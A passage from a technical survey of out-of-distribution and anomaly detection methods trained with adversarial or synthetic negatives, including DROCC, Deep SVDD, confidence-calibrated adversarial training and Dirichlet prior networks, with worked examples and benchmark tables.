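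*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to harmful requests. Three fixed text encoders embed about 40,000 harmless prompts, and a detector learns how a typical prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours, without seeing any harmful examples. On a benchmark of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts when it caught 95% of the offensive texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the harmless texts were instructions to an AI assistant, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising tweets. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning for a task damages the geometry that distance scores need. If so, training on adversarial negatives has to make up for damage that a separate detector with fixed features avoids.

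Distance scores have a weakness when ID and OOD texts come from the same source. In one test by Saghir, the ID texts were ordinary tweets and the OOD texts were hateful tweets of similar length. A simple classifier with access to labels reached an AUROC of 64.4% using nine features of a language model's internal states. The distance from the ID texts, computed from the same features, reached only 44.4%, so it ranked an ordinary tweet as more unusual than a hateful one more often than the reverse.

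This happens because a group's mean squared distance from a reference point is the sum of its centre's squared distance from that point and the group's spread around its centre. If the ID texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 9, their mean squared distance is 9. A group of OOD texts whose centre is 2 away and whose spread is 4 has a mean squared distance of 2² + 4 = 8, so it appears more typical than the ID texts. Similarly, the hateful tweets had a centre farther from the reference point than that of the ordinary tweets, but they were more tightly clustered around their own centre. The reversal did not occur on every dataset. Saghir also cites a benchmark of eight text datasets in which no method was best on all eight.

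## One-class detection with negatives from a shell around each point: DROCC

In one-class detection, also called anomaly detection, the training data contain only normal examples, such as brain recordings without seizures. There are no labelled classes, so an adversarial step cannot aim at a wrong class as it did in the text classifiers. *DROCC* (deep robust one-class classification; Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes negatives by reversing the direction of the search, which starts away from the data and moves towards points that the network still classifies as normal.

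### The assumption and the shell

Goyal and colleagues assume that normal data lie on a low-dimensional manifold that is locally linear and well sampled. On a locally linear manifold, the straight-line distance between nearby points is a good measure of how different they are. On a well-sampled one, every normal point has a training point close to it. If both hold, a point farther than some small radius r from every training point is probably anomalous. The negatives for a training point x_i come from the set

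N_i(r) = { x̃ : ‖x̃ − x_i‖₂ ≤ γr, and ‖x̃ − x_j‖₂ ≥ r for every training point x_j }

The factor γ limits how far the negatives can be from a training point. Goyal and colleagues usually set it to 2, but to 1 for images, which shrinks the shell to a sphere of radius r.

The network f gives each input a probability p of being normal. Its training loss, apart from a penalty on large weights, is

Σ_i [ ℓ(f(x_i), normal) + μ · max over x̃ in N_i(r) of ℓ(f(x̃), anomalous) ]

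where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and μ is the weight of the negatives. On a negative, the gradient of ℓ with respect to the network's score equals p. The correction is therefore strongest where the network is most confidently wrong, whereas the entropy and vacuity terms in the text methods are weakest there.

### The search for negatives

The network first trains for a while on normal data alone. After that, each training step does the following for every point x in the batch:

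1. Draw a starting displacement h, with each coordinate from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of ℓ(f(x + h), anomalous) with respect to h, divide it by its length, and add η times the result to h.
3. Project x + h onto the shell around x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Train the network to label x as normal and x + h as anomalous.

The projection keeps the direction of h and changes only its length. Suppose x = (1, 1), r = 2 and γ = 2, so the shell covers distances from 2 to 4. If the search reaches (4, 5), the displacement is (3, 4), with length 5. The projection multiplies it by 4/5, which gives (2.4, 3.2) and the point (3.4, 4.2). If the search reaches (1.6, 1.8), the displacement has length 1, so the projection doubles it and the point becomes (2.2, 2.6). A displacement of length 3 stays as it is.

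DROCC searches the shell by raising the loss for the label "anomalous". This loss is −log(1 − p), which grows with p, so the search leads to the point that the network rates as most normal. Kong and colleagues and Hu and Khan instead raise the loss on the original label, which can lead to points where the network already has low confidence. DROCC's search directly targets the errors that matter for a detector, which are anomalies rated as normal, but it can also lead to genuine normal data because they have a high p too.

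### Why the representation does not collapse

The negatives also solve a problem with Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map normal data close to a fixed centre c by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖². The anomaly score of a new input x is the distance between φ(x) and c.

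This loss does not require the network to map anomalies away from the centre c. Ruff and colleagues proved that if a layer has bias terms, which are constants added to its outputs, training can set that layer's other weights to zero and make the network output c for every input. Every anomaly score is then zero, and so is the loss, apart from its penalty on large weights. They call this hypersphere collapse. To prevent it, they remove the bias terms and choose a centre that differs from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. Goyal and colleagues consider such restrictions often insufficient in practice.

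With DROCC's loss, a constant output is no longer a good solution. If the network gives every input the same p, the loss for each training point is −log p − μ log(1 − p). For μ = 1 this loss is at least 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, but a network that separates normal points from negatives can bring it close to zero. DROCC can therefore use any architecture, including one with bias terms.

### Normal points inside the shell

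The definition of N_i(r) requires each point to be at least a distance r from every training point. Enforcing this at each step of the search takes a lot of computation, so Goyal and colleagues enforce only the distance from the starting point x_i.

This lets normal points into the shell. Suppose two training points lie at 0 and 1.5 on a line, with r = 1 and γ = 2. The point at 1.5 is in the shell around 0, so the network may be trained to label it both normal and anomalous. The full definition would exclude it. Such overlaps are more common when the training data cover the manifold well, which is also the assumption that justifies the shell. In high codimension, a random step would rarely land on a normal point, but this search moves toward points that look normal. Goyal and colleagues write that the search did not return normal points in practice, but they give no measurement.

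As a safeguard, DROCC can give the negatives a lower weight, μ, than the normal points. Where normal points and negatives are equally common, the predicted probability of being normal that minimizes the loss is 1/(1 + μ), or 50% for μ = 1 and 67% for μ = 0.5. However, the published settings use μ = 1, which weights negatives and normal points equally, in 18 of 25 anomaly detection experiments, including all those on tabular data and ImageNet.

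### Results, and a comparison with random negatives

On CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They also trained a version that chose negatives at random from the same set instead of by gradient search, a comparison missing from the work on text. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The nearest-neighbour method scores an image by its distance from the training images, and GEOM trains a network to recognise how an image has been flipped or rotated.

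| Normal class | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | DROCC, random negatives | DROCC | GEOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 69.0 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Automobile | 44.2 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 95.7 |
| Bird | 68.3 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 78.1 |
| Cat | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 72.4 |
| Deer | 76.7 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 73.6 | 87.8 |
| Dog | 50.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
| Frog | 72.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 83.4 |
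| Horse | 51.1 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 95.5 |
| Ship | 69.1 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Truck | 43.3 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 76.2 | 91.3 |
| Mean | 59.5 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

Random negatives account for about half of DROCC's lead over Deep SVDD. The gradient search adds another 4.9 points on average, with a gain of 17.5 points for deer and none for cats, frogs and ships.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to random sampling failing to find points close enough to the manifold. That explanation is incomplete, because with γ = 1 both versions place every negative at the same distance from its training image. It is also unclear how far the search moves each point. The list of settings for CIFAR-10 gives a step size of 0.001 for nine of the ten classes, although the main text mentions 0.1 and 0.01. A hundred steps of 0.001 would move a point by at most about 0.1 on a sphere with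 a radius between 8 and 40. If the list is right, the two sets of negatives have almost the same geometry, and the gain comes from the network's sensitivity to small adversarial changes, as probably happened with BERT.

GEOM did better than DROCC on every class except airplanes. Goyal and colleagues argue that GEOM depends on normal images having a standard orientation. When they added flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees to the data, GEOM's mean fell from 86.0% to 69.1%, while DROCC's fell from 74.2% to 71.6%. DROCC doesn't need a transformation suited to the data, so it can also run on inputs for which nobody knows one.

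On ten ImageNet classes, DROCC's mean AUROC was 72.8%, compared with 63.3% for Deep SVDD. DROCC also scored highest on two kinds of time series, but by small margins. Its AUROC was 98.2% for brain recordings with epileptic seizures, compared with 97.2% for the next best method, and 70.2% for recordings of the word "Marvin" among other spoken words, compared with 68.4% for Deep SVDD. On three tabular datasets, its F1 scores were 5 to 15 points higher than Deep SVDD's.

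### Learning which differences matter: DROCC-LF

Some detectors have a few examples of what they should reject. A device that wakes up at the word "Marvin" can be trained on other words as negatives, but no collection covers everything people say. An ordinary classifier may learn to react to "Mar" alone, and then "Marvelous" would also wake the device. Goyal and colleagues extended DROCC to this problem as DROCC-LF, which adds the usual classification loss on the known negatives and changes how the search measures distance.

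Plain Euclidean distance counts every coordinate equally, including those that contain only noise. DROCC-LF uses a Mahalanobis distance with one weight per coordinate:

‖x̃ − x‖²_Σ = Σ_j σ_j (x̃_j − x_j)², with σ_j = |∂f/∂x_j|

The weight σ_j measures how strongly coordinate j influences the network's output, and the algorithm updates it once per epoch. A negative now has to differ from x in influential coordinates.

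The projection now multiplies each coordinate of the displacement δ by its own factor, 1/(1 + τσ_j), instead of rescaling them all equally. A search over the single number τ finds the value that puts the point on the shell. For example, let σ = (1, 0.01), r = 1 and δ = (0.5, 3). The Euclidean length is 3.04, but the weighted length is only √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.58, so the point is too close to the training point. Setting τ ≈ −0.48 changes δ to about (0.95, 3.01), with nearly all of the change in the first, more influential coordinate. The method is somewhat circular, because a coordinate that the network wrongly ignores gets a low weight and adds little to the distance.

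In a synthetic test, two coordinates followed a sine wave and eight contained noise. DROCC learned an inaccurate boundary, while DROCC-LF's was nearly optimal. In another test, the networks were trained to accept handwritten zeros and reject ones, then tested on whether they also rejected zeros with half their pixels masked. With the threshold set to accept 3% of the inputs they should reject, an ordinary classifier recognised 54% of unmasked zeros. DROCC with known negatives but Euclidean distance recognised 98.2%, and DROCC-LF 99.4%, so the new distance contributed little here. It mattered more for wake words, where DROCC-LF recognised about 10 percentage points more of the real keywords than the other methods did when tested against synthesised near misses such as "marlin" and "arvin".

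### Later tests on tables and time series

The tabular results did not hold up under a different protocol. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (2021) includes new F1 scores that Goyal and colleagues themselves supplied. These scores follow the protocol of earlier work, which trains on half of the normal data and tests on the other half plus all anomalies. The table gives both sets of scores in percent.

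| Dataset | DROCC, original test | Deep SVDD, original test | DROCC, standard protocol | Deep SVDD, standard protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (heart recordings) | 69 | 54 | 46 | 54 |
| Thyroid (patient data) | 78 | 73 | 27 | 71 |

The same paper tested DROCC on five time-series datasets. Its AUROC was between 80% and 95% when one class was treated as normal, but fell to between 56% and 61% when all classes but one were. Most other methods' AUROC also fell a lot, but local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, still reached 93% on spoken digits and 90% on pen movements.

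Nearest-neighbour methods are a natural comparison for DROCC, which defines a point as anomalous if no training point lies within distance r. When DROCC's assumptions hold exactly, this rule can be applied without a network. Goyal and colleagues tested points shifted by 0.2 from a sine wave of normal data. DROCC reached an AUROC of 96.8% and Deep SVDD 65.9%, but the distance to the nearest training point reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, pixel distances detect anomalies poorly, so DROCC's lead there must come from features that the network learned.

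*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes diffusion time estimation (DTE), a method related to DROCC. DTE adds random noise of varying strength to normal points and trains a network to estimate the strength. The estimate is the anomaly score. This replaces DROCC's two labels with a graded target and needs no adversarial search. In a larger comparison on 57 tabular datasets from the ADBench collection, with only normal data for training, DTE beat DROCC and all the other methods except k-nearest neighbours, which scores a point by the distance to its k-th closest training point.

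ADBench may suit such methods unusually well. *MacrOData* (2026) concludes that ADBench's outliers probably resemble Gaussian noise and stand out in many features at once. But DROCC did no better on a newer collection of 790 datasets with real anomalies such as fraud and equipment failures. On that collection, *TaskBridge* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 66.0% for DROCC, ranking it 23rd of 31 methods, and 76.3% for k-nearest neighbours. Choi, Lee and Yoo took DROCC's settings from earlier work, whereas Goyal and colleagues had chosen a radius for each dataset. This disadvantages DROCC but is realistic, because a user with only normal data has no anomalies on which to tune the radius.

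*TaskBridge* itself had the best average rank in that comparison, without training a network on the dataset. It turns the normal rows into prediction tasks for a pretrained model of tabular data and flags rows that fit the predictions badly. Choi and colleagues perturb normal rows to imitate anomalies, but only to choose which prediction tasks to keep.

### Do the negatives enclose the data?

Negatives near the data are useful only if the network also rejects inputs from regions where it saw no negatives. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* argues that the negatives have to cover the boundary of the distribution on all sides, and that this boundary has two parts. The first is made up of points just off the manifold, such as a digit with faint specks in the background, and the second of points on the manifold but outside the distribution, such as a cleanly drawn zero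 that is narrower than anyone writes it.

Random points from DROCC's shell cover the region off the manifold, but not the region along the manifold past the edge of the distribution. If the manifold has 8 dimensions in a space of 784, a random step has about 1% of its squared length along the manifold. A step of length 10 from a point at the edge of the distribution therefore moves only about 1 past the edge and almost 10 off the manifold. The gradient search could do better, because once the network rejects most points off the manifold, the points it still accepts include those past the edge, and the search leads towards them. But it leads equally towards genuine normal points, which the simplified shell does not exclude.

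The 2019 method uses a variational autoencoder to make the two kinds of negatives separately. The autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, as do the generative models that Stutz and colleagues trained on digits.

- For negatives off the manifold, it computes the derivative of the decoder with respect to the code. The columns of this matrix are the tangent directions. It then picks a random unit vector v at right angles to all of them and takes x̃ = x + βv, with β between 0.1 and 1.
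- For negatives on the manifold, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the codes of each class and finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them. It samples codes on the surface of this ellipsoid and decodes them.

All negatives go into one additional class. Training for uniform predictions instead would have a weakness. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 1 far from the data. With an additional class, that confident prediction can be correct, although nothing guarantees that it will be in every direction. DROCC's label "anomalous" has the same advantage.

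With a code of 8 numbers, each MNIST image has 776 independent directions off the manifold. Two random ones are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a few negatives per image leave almost all directions untested. The paper calls full coverage "quite expensive" but finds that a few samples are enough in practice. The table gives its AUROCs in percent.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Softmax confidence | GAN negatives | Both kinds of negatives |
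|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 93.6 | 93.0 | 99.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 70.6 | 67.0 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Classes 5–9 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 93.8 |

So few samples may suffice because the negatives off the manifold mostly change background pixels. A network can reject all of them with a single rule, such as treating unusual brightness in the background as a sign of an outlier, without learning about each direction separately. That rule would also catch shoes and bags among images of shirts and trousers, because their outlines differ. It would not catch a clean 7 among the digits from 0 to 4, and on that task the negatives did not improve on softmax confidence. However, the rule does not explain the large gain on letters, because letters fill much the same pixels as digits. The negatives on the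 manifold may be responsible for that gain, but the published results combine both kinds.

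## Image classifiers taught to lose confidence along the adversarial direction

The methods for text and one-class detection give every negative the same target, however far it is from its training point. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) instead lowers the target confidence gradually as the perturbation grows. The method, CCAT, was designed to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks by rejecting low-confidence inputs, not to detect OOD inputs. But it makes its negatives in nearly the same way as the text methods, and it relies on the classifier staying uncertain in regions without training negatives.

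### The attack and the graded target

For a training image x of class y, CCAT looks for the perturbation δ that makes the classifier most confident in any wrong class:

maximise, over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the largest p_k(x + δ) with k ≠ y

CCAT's search, like DROCC's, targets confident errors directly, whereas raising the loss on the original label does not. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class 1% and every other class 11% at one point, and gives the true class 20% and one wrong class 80% at another. The loss on the original label is higher at the first point (4.6 against 1.6), even though the network is already almost as uncertain there as it should be. CCAT's search would choose the second point, where the network is confidently wrong.

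The target at x + δ mixes the true label with the uniform distribution U:

λ(δ) · (true label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · U, where λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

The exponent ρ controls how quickly the true label fades. Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, which makes the change very steep. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the perturbation | Weight of the true label | Target probability of the true class |
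|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.05ε | 0.60 | 64% |
| 0.1ε | 0.35 | 41% |
| 0.5ε | 0.001 | 10.1% |
| ε or more | 0 | 10% |

Each training batch is half clean images and half perturbed ones. The search for each perturbation takes 40 steps, keeping a step only if it raises the confidence in a wrong class and otherwise shrinking the step size. It starts either from the clean image or from a random perturbation whose size is drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. Drawing the start uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball would give much less variety in size, because on MNIST half the starts would be larger than 0.999ε.

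### Why low confidence should extend beyond the training radius

Standard adversarial training does not constrain the network's predictions outside the ball of radius ε. The network should not extend its confident prediction in every direction, because some directions lead to other classes. Stutz and colleagues plotted the predicted probabilities along adversarial directions and often found a confident wrong prediction just outside the ball.

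A uniform prediction avoids this problem because it is reasonable almost anywhere away from the data. The steep target also makes the prediction nearly flat well before the edge of the ball, so the network has no trend to continue beyond it. Stutz and colleagues tested points on a straight line from an image of a 2 to an image of a 7. CCAT's prediction quickly became uniform and its confidence rose again only near the 7, while the adversarially trained network was confident along the whole line.

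This argument relies on the network's generalisation and does not require adversarial directions to be perpendicular to the data manifold. The theorem on ReLU networks implies that CCAT can at best move the overconfident region outside the range of valid images.

### When the ball contains another class

Stutz and colleagues compare how the two training methods handle overlapping balls, using an example with two points on a line. The point 0 belongs to class 2 and makes up a share p₀ of the data, while the point ε belongs to class 1 and makes up the rest. Each point lies in the ball around the other.

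Suppose p₀ = 0.8. Adversarial training penalises the worst prediction in each ball, and both balls contain both points. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives class 2 an 80% probability at both points, so it misclassifies all the data at ε and has an error rate of 20%. Adding an equal number of clean examples does not change the solution.

CCAT trains each point on its own label and also as a negative for the other point. At 0, the label for class 2 has weight 0.8 and the uniform target has weight 0.2, so the best prediction for class 2 is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90%. At ε, the label for class 1 has weight 0.2 and the uniform target has weight 0.8, so the best prediction for class 1 is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%. Both predictions are correct. In general, Stutz and colleagues proved that CCAT's error is zero if

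λ(ε) < min( p₀/(1 − p₀), (1 − p₀)/p₀ )

The formula for λ gives λ(ε) = 0, so the condition always holds.

The uniform target favours no class, so a negative that lands on real data lowers the confidence there without changing the predicted class. This is an advantage over a target that favours a wrong class. However, the proposition covers only classification errors, and negatives can still make a detector reject real data by pushing its confidence below the rejection threshold. With p₀ = 0.9, the confidence at ε is 0.55, so a threshold of 0.6, about the value used for SVHN, would reject the real data point there.

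### Tests with larger perturbations and other norms

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. For each kind of perturbation, they ran seven attacks with up to 50 random restarts and up to 5,000 iterations. Some attacks follow the gradient and others use only the network's outputs. For each image, they counted only the most confident adversarial example from all attacks. The robust error is the share of errors among images that pass the threshold before or after the attack.

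CCAT used only ℓ∞ perturbations in training, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The tests also used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. The table compares CCAT with standard adversarial training (AT) on the same mixture of clean and perturbed images. Values are robust errors in percent, except in the last row, which gives the share of inputs accepted.

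| Attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, training radius | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, larger (0.4 or 0.06) | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2 (3 or 2) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1 (18 or 24) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0 (15 or 10) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
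| Border pixels only | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Distal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The ℓ2 attacks leave the training region. On CIFAR-10, a training perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.03 × √3072 = 1.66, so a perturbation of length 2 always lies outside. Low confidence extended to these inputs fairly well. But CCAT had almost no advantage on CIFAR-10 against larger perturbations in the norm used for training, which are the most direct test of extrapolation.

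A distal input starts as random noise, which the attack then changes within the training radius to raise the classifier's confidence. CCAT rejected all of these inputs, even though none of its negatives started from noise. But they are far OOD inputs and not especially hard to detect, because a detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepted none on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

CCAT also preserved accuracy better than adversarial training. With no inputs rejected, the error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 8.3% for ordinary training, 10.1% for CCAT and 16.6% for adversarial training.

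Adversarial training with CCAT's attack but the original labels had a robust error of 52.5% on SVHN, close to the 54.9% with the usual attack. CCAT itself had 38.5%, so the improvement came from the target rather than the attack. Making the target steeper did not always reduce the error, which on SVHN was 43.0% for ρ = 1, 32.8% for ρ = 6 and 36.3% for ρ = 12.

CCAT is robust only when it can reject low-confidence images. Without a rejection threshold, its robust error on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for adversarial training. It was also worse at separating correctly classified images from successful adversarial examples on that dataset, with an AUROC of 60% compared with 65% for adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues consider AUROC unsuitable here because it includes thresholds that reject many clean images.

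### Stronger attacks and the cost of rejection

The original experiments suggested that CCAT was difficult to attack thoroughly. On SVHN, extending one attack from 200 to 1,000 iterations raised the robust error from 5.0% to 22.8%. The error was 23.6% under the best single attack and 39.1% under all attacks together, compared with 52.1% and 56.0% for adversarial training. A flat prediction probably gives a gradient search little to follow, so a failed search is weak evidence that no confident error exists nearby.

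In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) used a stronger attack that runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most confident result. For the larger ℓ∞ perturbations, the share of images that CCAT either classified correctly or rejected fell from 38.2% under the earlier gradient attack to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN. On MNIST it fell only from 85.3% to 75.5%.

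The next table gives the error rates, in percent, that Chen and colleagues measured with all their attacks combined. Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error. The thresholds reject 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Adversarial training with rejection | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training radius) | 8.4 | 16.8 |
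| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 |
| SVHN, 8/255 (training radius) | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (training radius) | 50.0 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5 | 91.2 |

CCAT keeps its advantage at larger radii only on MNIST. These attacks all used the ℓ∞ norm, so they do not overturn the results for other norms or for distal inputs, but the original figures for those may also be too low.

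Chen and colleagues also object that such tests do not count rejection as an error. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, they found a perturbation of at most 0.02 per pixel that makes CCAT reject the image. Counting these rejections as errors raises CCAT's error on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 from 24.5% to 99.4%. CCAT's training target explains much of this, because at a perturbation of 0.02, one fifteenth of ε, the target probability of the true class is only about 55%. This steep drop in target confidence should help low confidence extend outwards, but it also removes the margin around real images.

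Consistent prediction-based rejection uses no negatives. It starts from an adversarially trained network, searches a small neighbourhood of each new input for a point with a different predicted class, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 the error was 43.3% at the training radius and 82.9% at twice that radius. The method catches only inputs near a decision boundary, so it misses an OOD input in the middle of a confidently classified region.

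*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) identifies another weakness. CCAT's target calibrates the probability of the true class, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the classifier has to use its largest probability instead. The two differ whenever the prediction is wrong, so the calibration may fail on the inputs the classifier should reject.

### Random noise and adversarial noise

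Hein and colleagues made their noise negatives by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels uniformly at random, then smoothing the result and restoring its contrast. They trained one network on this noise directly. For another, they first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, using 40 gradient steps to raise that network's largest class probability. Comparing the two networks isolates the effect of the adversarial search.

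A search that starts from noise is very unlikely to reach a real image, so these negatives avoid the conflict in the two-point example. But they are much farther from the data than CCAT's negatives.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for separating clean test images from attacked noise and from attacked images. The test search for attacked noise used 200 steps. Attacked images were changed by up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

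| Training data | Attacked input | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | Test images | 35.8 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | Test images | 0.4 | 0.9 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |
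| CIFAR-100 | Test images | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.7 |

The ordinary networks were almost always more confident on attacked inputs than on real images, except on attacked MNIST digits. Training on random noise barely reduced this failure on three of the four datasets. There, the networks learned to reject typical noise but were still 95% to 99% confident on attacked noise. The adversarial search removed the failure, presumably because, as in the spheres experiment, it found confident regions that random sampling almost never hits.

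Training on adversarial noise helped only partly with attacked images, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is no better than guessing. CCAT generalised better in the opposite direction, from perturbed images to attacked noise, although the attack in its CIFAR-10 test could change each pixel by only 0.03.

### Dirichlet targets for adversarial images

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, combine a correct label with a lack of evidence. The target parameters for their prior network's Dirichlet output are β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, with β = 100 for clean images and, for example, β = 1 for adversarial ones. With ten classes this gives:

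| Input | Target parameters | Probability of the correct class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (101, 1, …, 1) | 92% | 0.09 |
| Adversarial image | (2, 1, …, 1) | 18% | 0.91 |

The adversarial target is wide but not completely flat, since the correct class is still twice as probable as any other. Training on it therefore teaches the classifier to predict the right class with high uncertainty, whereas CCAT's target at radius ε contains no information about the class. Malinin and Gales describe their method as a generalisation of adversarial training.

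The main technical change is to reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and output. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, so half of the labels give the target Dirichlet parameters (101, 1) and half give (1, 101). With the divergence from target to output, a single Dirichlet distribution has to cover both peaks, which lowers its total strength (the sum of its parameters) and makes the ambiguous image look OOD. With the reverse divergence, the best output has the average parameters, (51, 51). The strength stays at 102, and the even split between the two classes expresses the ambiguity.

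Malinin and Gales created each adversarial training image with a single gradient-sign step towards a chosen wrong class. For testing, they used a stronger iterative attack that tries to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest of the prediction unchanged. If it succeeds, the predicted class changes but the apparent uncertainty does not. They reported the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, which is at most 0.5.

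After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, this rate was 0.25 for the prior network and 0.5 for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and versions of both that average over random dropout. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. The prior network mainly increased the computation that attacks needed, because they succeeded more often with more iterations. Given the later results on CCAT, it is unsafe to assume that the remaining resistance would survive a better attack.

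Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, take the opposite approach and train the network to keep its evidence the same when an attack perturbs the image. They compared many adversarial training methods and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made uncertainty less useful for identifying wrong predictions. Their own method searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, then penalises that change. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the total strength changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%.

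On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than the earlier adversarial training methods, averaged over clean and attacked images. The result suggests that lowering the confidence is not the only way to get useful uncertainty at the small radii of ordinary attacks, where an image still shows its original class. But keeping the evidence stable inside a small ball does not train the network to have little evidence far outside it, as OOD detection requires.

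### Natural OOD images

Attacked images and natural OOD images pose different problems because an attacker searches for the network's most confident error, while a natural image, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, is not adapted to the network. Of the three main designs here, only that of Hein and colleagues has results on natural OOD images for networks trained on adversarial negatives. The table lists some of these results as AUROCs in percent.

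| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 88.3 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
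| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

Across their 15 tests on natural images, random noise raised the AUROC by an average of 2.7 points, and the adversarial search added another 1.0. The two tests with SVHN as OOD data account for nearly three quarters of the gain from random noise. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the search raised the AUROC on attacked noise from 3.2% to 99.9% but changed the results on natural images by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Removing a network's worst errors near noise therefore has little effect on how well it detects unfamiliar photographs.

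Malinin and Gales also tested prior networks on natural OOD images, but they trained these networks on real auxiliary outliers instead of adversarial images. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the AUROC was 98.2% against SVHN and 95.7% against scenes from LSUN, compared with 89.5% and 93.2% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. With CIFAR-100 as training data and Tiny ImageNet as outliers, the AUROC was 100.0% against LSUN but only 57.8% against CIFAR-10, compared with 76.5% for the ensemble on CIFAR-10. Training on real outliers can also fail when the OOD images resemble the training data more than the outliers do.

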